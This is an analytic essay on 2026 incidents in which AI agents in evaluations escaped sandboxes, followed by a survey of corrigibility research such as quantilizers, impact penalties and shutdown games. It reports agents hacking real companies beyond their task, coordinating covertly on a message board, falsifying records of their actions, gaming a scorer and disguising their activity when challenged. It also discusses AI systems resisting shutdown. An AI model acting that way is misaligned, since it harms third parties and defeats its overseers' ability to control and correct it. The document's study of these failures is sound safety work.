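In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the benchmark's 898 tasks requires an agent to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which OpenAI intended to isolate from the internet and the other agents. But OpenAI explains in its technical report that agents often need to install software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal service that fetched software packages.

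The isolation failed at this shared service. In May, agents in training runs began using it to leave each other notes, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through it. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July, which also erased the notes, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

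Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the new board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

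The agents were trying to pass their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents on the board soon worked out how to produce the right flag without solving the task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

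Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

Both companies noticed parts of this activity, but it took OpenAI a long time to put them together.

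| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage still didn't understand its significance |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 4–5 | The package service crashed under the agents' traffic | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its tests |
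| July 13–16 | Hugging Face found intruders | It locked them out and announced the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI began stopping the tests nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. The June alert came two weeks before any agent ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An alert restrains a system only if somebody acts on it, and in June the people who responded let the test continue.

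Stopping the agents seemed to work. Early on July 12, many of those on the board, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though the shutdown may not explain the whole fall, because the agents had also found little there that helped them. These agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and an agent that had copied itself elsewhere would have been harder to stop.

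The message board also weakened the limits on each agent's budget, because nobody had capped what the group could do together. The agent that started the board passed a file of its findings to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. While active, the second agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. It also had other agents recruit volunteers, who were near the end of their budgets, for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have alone.

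### Cases at Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company's finding that Claude had broken into three real organisations over six runs, the earliest in April. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, as Anthropic had intended, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the internet available. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise, and it targeted one company because the company's name matched a fictional name in the test.

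In the most serious incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems and sent credentials to Claude from a security company that had installed the package to check it for malware. Automated scanners removed it about an hour after publication.

Claude had first tried to get a phone number to open an account there, and it made several attempts to obtain money for the number. This answers part of the question Rep. Casar's office raised. The attempts failed, but Claude then found a free way to register without a phone number, so a strict spending limit would not have prevented the attack.

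Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this low rate may be weak evidence of Claude's self-restraint. If most of the runs took place in sandboxes with no way out, Claude had no opportunity to overstep in them.

The Anthropic case also resembles that of the engineer who mistakenly lists an outside server as part of the project. One misunderstanding left the network open and led to Claude being told that everything it could reach was a permitted target. Even a model that follows its instructions perfectly could attack a real company under those conditions, although a more cautious one might have noticed that the systems were real.

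AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests of hacking ability. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in 12, which is roughly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. But the two organisations gave their agents different tasks and access, so the gap doesn't show that one set of models was less restrained.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes AISI's account of the worst sequence, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to try to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages to real people, some with harmful files attached.

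AISI had restricted what the agent could reach on the network. AISI's security alert first went off when the agent got around some of those restrictions, so they helped AISI detect the bypass even though they didn't prevent it.

Other cases are less well documented. Techdirt also reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki in May, used it as a message board and made some edits under a name resembling its administrator's. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. In his blog post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green mentions a milder case at Google, where the Gemini model attacked some websites (Green, 2026).

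### How far the evidence reaches

None of the three best-documented cases is a clean test of an agent doing ordinary work behind carefully built limits.

| Case | Had the testers asked for hacking? | What went wrong with the limit? | Did the agent know the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, against test programs | Agents found unknown flaws in a shared service | Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope |
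| Anthropic | Yes, in a supposed simulation | The internet connection was open by mistake | The prompt described the boundary wrongly |
| AISI | Yes, in tests of hacking ability | The agent got around some network restrictions | Probably, since it disguised its activity when challenged |

OpenAI had also switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. In OpenAI's later tests, using ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if these measures had reduced the number of attacking agents from 700 to 7, those seven could still have included the one that found the way in.

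OpenAI's instructions to hack don't fully explain why the agents attacked real systems. On May 8, an agent in a training run was working on a spreadsheet whose source files were online, where it couldn't reach them. It tried to break through the package service to get internet access, but failed. Nobody had asked it to hack, and OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent was trying to get a missing file, much like the agent with the payment program.

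OpenAI also had considerable influence over the evidence about its own case. It set the dates the outside investigation covered and could redact information that wasn't public. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions the investigators had published earlier. But the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. However, OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts, and the investigators took no payment. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

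The investigators had only six days on site and far more text than three people could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. It made errors they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of the agents' own actions. The ones they found were small and obvious, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones.

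James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard and one of the designers of Guillotine, calls the companies' explanations plausible but says outsiders can't fully verify them. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, he praises OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing what they found, but points out that the public can't know how many similar incidents went unreported.

### Neglected precautions or misaligned models?

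Many security practitioners attribute the July attack to a failure to take ordinary precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, thinks that even an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped this way and hacked most networks. He wrote, "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes."

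Coder's chief executive similarly argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that a properly configured sandbox would have made the incident unfold very differently, though as a software vendor he has a commercial interest in saying so. He also describes a scale for rating sandboxes from 0 to 4. At level 1, a program can ignore the restriction, while at level 3 the core of the operating system enforces it and nobody can undo it once in place. People use the word "sandbox" for both, so knowing that an agent was sandboxed reveals little about how well it was contained.

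Plenty of evidence supports this view. Green says OpenAI rebuilt its package service without fixing a flaw in the underlying operating system that had been public for weeks. Thousands of sandboxes relied on that service, so it was an obvious way for many of them to fail at once. OpenAI also estimates that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

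But the agents also used flaws that nobody had known about, both in the package service and at Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and thought it was sound. Installing every available security update would have closed the known holes but not these, so ordinary precautions would also have had to limit the damage after a first break-in.

Many safety researchers focus instead on what the agents did once they had a way out. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined it. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack went beyond their intended task. One agent noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

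A few agents showed restraint. Some refused to take part after describing the attack as unethical. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Yet both were involved in attacking a company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what agents did, and that no agent tried to alert a human.

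Other agents could also weaken an agent's restraint. In one case, an agent paused because the system it was about to attack belonged to Hugging Face and was not part of the test. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Similarly, in AISI's simulated tests, Astra later treated automated messages as approval.

OpenAI found that some of this behaviour had grown during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. Better firewalls could block such an agent but wouldn't change what it had learned to try. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

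Techdirt objects to calling these agents "rogue" because the word suggests a human kind of rebellion. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Both accounts make the agents sound less sinister, but they provide little reassurance about self-restraint, because an agent pursuing only a high score can still break into a company if that looks useful.

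The two explanations are compatible. In the earlier formula's terms, engineers had overlooked a serious option (*q*), and most agents that found it took it (*r*). Better security would have reduced *q*, and better alignment would have reduced *r*. People disagree mainly about what will work against stronger models. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

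### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

On September 14, 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a long attempt to reconcile the two camps. They argue that alignment alone is not enough to prevent loss-of-control incidents, and they favour more work on AI control, by which they mean security for AI agents. Control in this sense largely corresponds to external limits and the monitoring that supports them.

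Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security practitioners that OpenAI didn't protect itself adequately, and say known control methods would have prevented the July incident. But they don't think applying 30-year-old security techniques to AI will be enough, because agents will keep improving. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, but only if developers invest enough in it.

They also agree with safety researchers that the problem is urgent and needs new policies as well as technical work. Their disagreement is about where extra effort would do the most good. They think further investment in control is likelier to be effective than further investment in alignment, because companies have neglected control techniques that already exist. They want three kinds of investment:

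- research into controlling more capable agents
- work to turn existing research into tools that companies can use
- changes within companies to make sure that staff use those tools

To encourage this, they would make AI companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how the companies govern themselves. These standards could also slow development, which they see as a way to end the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things.

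Kapoor and Narayanan don't treat an escaped agent as inherently catastrophic. They would identify the particular harms it could do and build defences against each. They consider hacking the most urgent, because agents can do it without human help, but also mention biological risks and military AI. These defences are external limits in a broad sense, since they restrict what an agent can achieve after it escapes, but they work less well against harms that nobody has identified.

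They concede that the incidents exposed mistakes in their earlier work. They had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field, such as hacking, while remaining weaker in others.

But they think the incidents support their view that AI becomes dangerous gradually. The behaviour was discovered while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Most of the evidence fits this. For instance, the agents that falsified records in July were trying to fool an automated scorer, and investigators found no sign in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive people. However, AISI's agent tried to look harmless to people, and Anthropic didn't discover its own April incident until July.

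In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If she is right, developers can't count on improving their limits after each new failure.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case about what companies should do next. OpenAI could have stopped the test in June without solving any deep problem in alignment. But their recommendation is about where more investment helps most now, when many companies haven't taken the easy steps. It doesn't follow that control will remain the better investment once they have, or that it will be enough for much more capable systems.

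The line between control and alignment is also less clear than the recommendation suggests. OpenAI's hundredfold improvement came partly from the instructions ChatGPT normally receives. Instructions don't block anything, so they help only if the model tends to follow them.

### Mickens and Green on what isolation misses

Mickens says some people dismissed the danger of escapes as science fiction as recently as 2025. He thinks the incidents show that even leading developers can't guarantee aligned behaviour in every situation. He wants new hardware and software to restrain models that misbehave, but says getting companies to use these protections is a key challenge. He thinks it isn't too late for regulation, though people first need to agree on how much speed to give up for safety.

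In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. Personal assistants could do the same through email or shared documents. An instruction that got each agent to pass it on could then spread like a computer worm. Green says OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will spread self-copying instructions, although he knows of no case outside a test.

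A sandbox around each agent can't prevent this if the agents need to exchange messages for their work. Lampson was mainly concerned about secrets leaking through legitimate channels, but AI agents can also receive harmful instructions through them.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, makes a related distinction between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. In its example, an agent's permissions for a gym's booking service covered which part of the service it could use, but not whose reservations it could change. Similarly, OpenAI had good reason to let its agents contact the package service, but not to let them use it as a message board.

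### What the developers changed

OpenAI responded to the July attack by strengthening both kinds of safeguard. It isolated its sandboxes more strictly, restricted internet access, and redesigned its networks so that breaking into one service should no longer be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. The redesign addresses the common-cause failure at the package service, but engineers may find it hard to show that no shared weakness remains.

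The company also began requiring automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in tests or trial-and-error training. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff who had linked an alert to the test let the test continue. The monitoring still depends on agents writing down their reasoning, and Astra can do harder tasks than Sol without writing its reasoning down.

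To improve self-restraint, OpenAI is training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It says it has already built many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models. Astra's perfect score for resisting improper instructions from other agents is consistent with this, although its supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation show that the problem isn't solved.

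OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to the company's September post *Path to Astra*. On August 26, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company said the delays had come at significant cost. It restarted that run two days later.

In September, another agent escaped during training. Green reports that it reached an outside chatbot and that OpenAI then paused further reinforcement learning for its latest internal model. The Press Trust of India dates the escape to September 20 and reports that the agent got past a filter on internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead links the pause to earlier incidents in which agents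 had probed US government websites, and reports that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The reports describe no serious damage from the September escape, and OpenAI reacted much faster than it had in the summer. But the escape came less than a month after the company announced its stronger isolation. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra soon afterwards but has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so work on its most capable models has evidently resumed in some form. Anthropic began its own pause in November, but said this was not because of any incident.

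Developers outside the big companies have also been building better sandboxes. In November, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released tools that keep an agent outside the sandbox and run only the code it writes inside. The tools can restrict that code to an approved list of sites and let it use a service without access to the password. In the payment example, the agent would have no password to find in the configuration file. But the list still has to include whatever the agent needs for its work, and in July OpenAI's agents got out through a service they had permission to use.

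## Can a system be designed to limit itself?

OpenAI's agents found new flaws in the package service because they searched for them, so an agent that never searched would have been safer behind the same barrier. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) compare the problem to fixing a toaster that burns bread. A sensible engineer changes the heating coil instead of adding a refrigerating element to offset the heat. They think it is unwise to build a system that has reasons to resist its creators and then rely on it being unable to do so.

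Researchers have proposed several ways to build the limit into the system's goals or decision rule. Most come with a proof, but every proof rests on assumptions that may not hold for a trained model.

### Why a modest goal isn't enough

Suppose the engineer tells the agent to make the payment program as reliable as possible. No matter how many bugs the agent has fixed, more computing power, more money and more time before shutdown would help it look for others. The goal doesn't mention any of these things, but it always gives the agent a reason to get more of them. Very different goals give a system reasons to acquire the same resources and to keep itself running, which Bostrom and others call instrumental convergence.

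This argument has a mathematical version. Suppose nine of ten possible outcomes require the system to stay switched on. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, there is a 90% chance that its favourite requires staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends this kind of reasoning to systems that don't always choose the best option.

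Developers don't pick a system's goals at random, though. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that knowing what a system would do under most rearrangements of its goals reveals little about what it will do with the goals it has. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying switched on may help with one of a system's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for people's wishes. So the tendency to grab resources isn't inevitable, but developers who want to rule it out need to know what the system's goals are and how it weighs them.

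An obvious remedy is to give the system a target it can reach. Such a system is a satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term for an agent that accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The engineer might tell the agent to get all 500 tests to pass and then stop.

The satisficing rule limits the result but not the means. Suppose the agent can think of 20 plans that would get the tests to pass, and one of them is to break into the outside server. The rule permits all 20 because they all meet the target. If the agent takes the first plan it finds, and the break-in is the easiest to find, it will break in.

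Uncertainty can also restore the agent's incentive to acquire resources. If the agent has to be 99.9% sure that the repair works, it may acquire more computers to check its work, and if it has to be 99.9999% sure, it may acquire many more.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limits on how hard a system pursues its goal. The company's researchers expect a general limit to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it would restrict good planning as well as bad. They are more positive about limiting how far ahead training rewards a system for planning. For example, a model that writes its own tests and then writes code to pass them can learn to write easy tests. If developers judge the tests when the model writes them, and never reward it for how well the later code scores, training gives it no incentive to write easy ones. But this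 discourages only schemes that earn reward in a later step. A model could still learn to cheat within a single step if the people or programs judging that step fail to detect it.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a way to get better results than ordinary behaviour without searching for the most extreme option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger with a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and has no regard for whether it crashes the market. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, works as follows:

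1. Start with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what careful engineers do when they repair similar programs.
2. Rank the actions by how well they achieve the goal.
3. Keep only the top fraction *q*, measured by how often the trusted people take those actions.
4. Choose at random from what is left, in proportion to how often they take each one.

With *q* = 0.01, the system picks at random from the best 1% of the engineers' repairs. With *q* = 1, it imitates the engineers, and as *q* approaches zero, it picks the best repair that any of them might make.

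The guarantee comes from the last step. If the engineers take action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm the action does, which is never negative. Adding up over all actions gives

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

The sum on the right is the expected harm when the engineers do the work themselves. If their chance of causing a disaster on a job is one in a million and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times as high, or one in ten thousand. It reaches that figure only if every disastrous action falls in the top 1%. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous.

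*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has inspected each one. Someone who searched for the apple with the most extreme qualities might do much worse.

But the bound applies to a single choice. If a system makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The bound weakens even faster when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, and engineers would take all three on one job in a billion. A system that quantilizes each step separately can make each one 100 times as likely, and the whole sequence a million times as likely, which raises its chance from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

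Developers can avoid this by having the system choose one plan for the whole job, so that the factor of 100 applies only once. They then need a trusted distribution of whole plans, and the system gets only one chance to improve on what people would do.

The other weak point is the trusted distribution. By the rule of three, it takes about three million disaster-free jobs to show that engineers cause a disaster on at most one job in a million. If the company has records of only 30,000 disaster-free jobs, it can claim only that the base risk is at most one in ten thousand, and the quantilizer's bound rises to 1%. With a base risk of 1%, the bound is 100%, which gives no protection.

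Even a distribution safe on average can be unsafe on a particular task. Suppose 1% of attempts at an almost impossible task cheat, and only the cheats produce the right answer. The top 1% then consists entirely of cheats, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 always cheats. Any safety a quantilizer has comes from the trusted distribution, not from sampling at random. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes quantilizers among the decision rules he analyses for power-seeking.

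The formula also restricts good ideas as much as bad ones. If engineers would think of a brilliant repair once in a billion jobs, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in ten million. Quantilizers therefore suit work where the best 1% of human attempts would be good enough. They are much less suited to superhuman research, which is the work people most want a superintelligent system to do.

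### Penalising large changes in power

A quantilizer needs examples of safe behaviour. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, take a different approach called attainable utility preservation. They penalise an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Breaking expensive factory equipment makes it harder to produce many kinds of goods, for instance, so a penalty for lost abilities discourages breakage without anyone having to write a rule about equipment. The agent's reward is

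*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. *R* is the ordinary reward for the task. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) measures how well the agent could achieve another goal, *i*, if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The sums run over all the other goals, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

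Suppose the agent with the payment program has three such goals: answering customers' questions, producing last year's accounts and running a large simulation. If it does nothing, its scores for these are 10, 6 and 4, which add up to 20. Fixing the bug earns a reward of 1, and *λ* is 0.67.

| Action | Scores for the other goals | Total change | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 6, 4 | 0 | 0 |
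| Fix the bug carefully | 10, 5, 4 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Fix it by deleting old records | 10, 0, 4 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Take over other servers, then fix it | 16, 10, 24 | 30 | −0.005 |

The agent chooses the careful repair. Taking over the servers would improve its position on every goal, but this scores worse than doing nothing because the penalty covers gains as well as losses. If the careful repair weren't available, the agent would delete the records, since deletion scores 0.80 and doing nothing scores 0. Raising *λ* to 4 would prevent that by lowering the score for deletion to −0.2.

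Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise lose.

They tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, small computer games in which an agent moves from square to square. In each, the agent could cause a side effect that its reward didn't account for: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt to break, or stopping a pallet it should have left alone. An ordinary agent caused the side effect in the first three games. The full version of the method got the best possible result in all five.

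The other goals in these tests were random. The researchers usually used 30 of them, but five were enough in the crate game. This is the most encouraging finding, because it suggests designers don't have to guess which abilities will matter.

The experiments also show that a small design choice can easily undo the protection. When Turner and colleagues penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch. When they compared each action with a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, which made the world more like the one in which it had never acted. A version that couldn't look ahead also disabled the off-switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and the difference was small because it could still disable the switch after waiting. In a simplified case with their default settings, the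 penalty was 1 when it should have been 250.

The method also treats doing nothing as its safe reference point, which is reasonable for an agent repairing a copy of some code but not for one driving a car. The agent has to estimate its own abilities correctly, and it might avoid the penalty by building a second agent whose abilities don't count as its own.

Somebody also has to choose *λ*. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust *λ* while the system is running, with a mathematical guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This would work well for frequent, minor harms, but it is much less useful for a harm that can happen only once.

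### Accepting correction

If a system lets people correct its goals, they don't have to get those goals right at the first attempt. Soares and colleagues expect a corrigible system to accept correction and shutdown, and not to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems.

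The simplest case studied is an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The agent expects 6. It can get 10 by blocking the button, so it will give up anything worth less than 4 to block it. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 15, the agent expects 12.5 and will give up to 2.5 to get somebody to press the button. It might also do something alarming on purpose so that somebody presses it.

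The two values have to match exactly, and the value of normal operation changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method called utility indifference, which recalculates the value of shutting down for each action. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives a correction equal to

(value it expected if nobody pressed) − (value it expected from shutting down)

Proofs show that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't accept even a small loss on its task to change the chance of a press. But they also show that it won't accept a small loss to keep itself easy to shut down. If it writes software for heavy machinery, for example, it won't spend any time making the machines obey the shutdown button.

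The agent can also have a reason to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent then expects 10 if the button isn't pressed, and it receives the same amount when the arm presses it. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An agent that can't reach the button might instead do damage whenever it is unlucky, so that people press the button.

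*Corrigibility* (2015) found no solution that met all its requirements. A later paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), includes a proof of corrigibility for a modified agent in a broad range of simplified worlds that satisfy certain conditions.

### The off-switch game

Utility indifference makes the agent neutral about the shutdown button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give it a positive reason to leave the button alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide.

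Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (8 − 4), and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the person approves the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 8 on average. The robot gains by leaving the off-switch alone because the person can tell whether the plan is good and the robot can't.

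Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the person chooses rationally and the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain whether its plan is good, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake.

How much human error the robot should accept depends on how uncertain it is about its plan. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting in the example is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting at once if *e* is below one in three. But if the robot becomes 99% sure that its plan is good, it should wait only if *e* is below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that overriding a person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

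This is a problem for long-term self-restraint, because a system usually becomes more confident as it learns. People may lose little when it stops deferring to them if its confidence is justified, but it may become confident in a mistake if developers have given it the wrong idea of what people could want. Soares and colleagues describe a system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may run experiments to learn whether stimulants or opiates work better, but it has no doubt that satisfaction is what counts. They would expect it to resist attempts to stop it from drugging everyone.

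The proof also assumes that the robot's basic aim is to serve the person. Developers would have to train the robot to have that aim and then check that they had succeeded, and both tasks are large parts of the alignment problem.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem about the shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button either pressed or unpressed will reliably try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Several such theorems also assume that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that, given any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes dropping that assumption.

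People often have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music probably still can't if the law career pays an extra $100 a year. If they were exactly indifferent, the $100 would decide it. Thornley wants an agent to have incomplete preferences about how long it runs. It should prefer better results to worse ones when comparing runs of the same length, but have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent never gives anything up to make a longer or shorter run more likely.

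Thorstad questions whether the original theorem describes the dangerous case. An agent that would ordinarily prefer to keep running may change its mind when people urgently ask it to stop, either because it cares about their wishes or because it takes the request as evidence that something is wrong. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found on the pavement but drops it when he asks. He adds that when DeepMind researchers told three leading models how to comply with a shutdown, the resistance seen in earlier tests disappeared. This makes shutdown resistance look less inevitable, but the argument relies on the agent giving enough weight to what people want, and Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that don't.

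Training an agent to have no preference about its running time takes an unusual reward. The agent plays the same game many times without remembering its earlier choices, and in each run it collects coins and chooses between a long and a short run. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the reward for a coin as

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

This *λ* is a discount between 0 and 1, unrelated to the penalty weight above. The coin is worth *c*, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The current run is number *i*, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and *k* is the number of lengths available. Suppose *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run twice. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Repetition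 lowers the reward, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random each time and then collect all the coins it can.

Thornley et al. (2025) trained very simple agents this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. These agents chose fairly randomly between run lengths. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary agents did, by 11% or 18% depending on the training algorithm.

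The researchers later tested two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 questions in which the model could give something up to delay its shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post on the later version of the work, gives the results.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
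| Questions where that was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training questions didn't involve paying to change the odds of a shutdown, so the models applied what they learned to a new kind of choice. But a 23% or 30% chance of interfering is still high. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown in cases where Thornley's theory says it should, so it may have learned a cruder rule than intended. The tests were also multiple-choice questions, with no real shutdown at stake.

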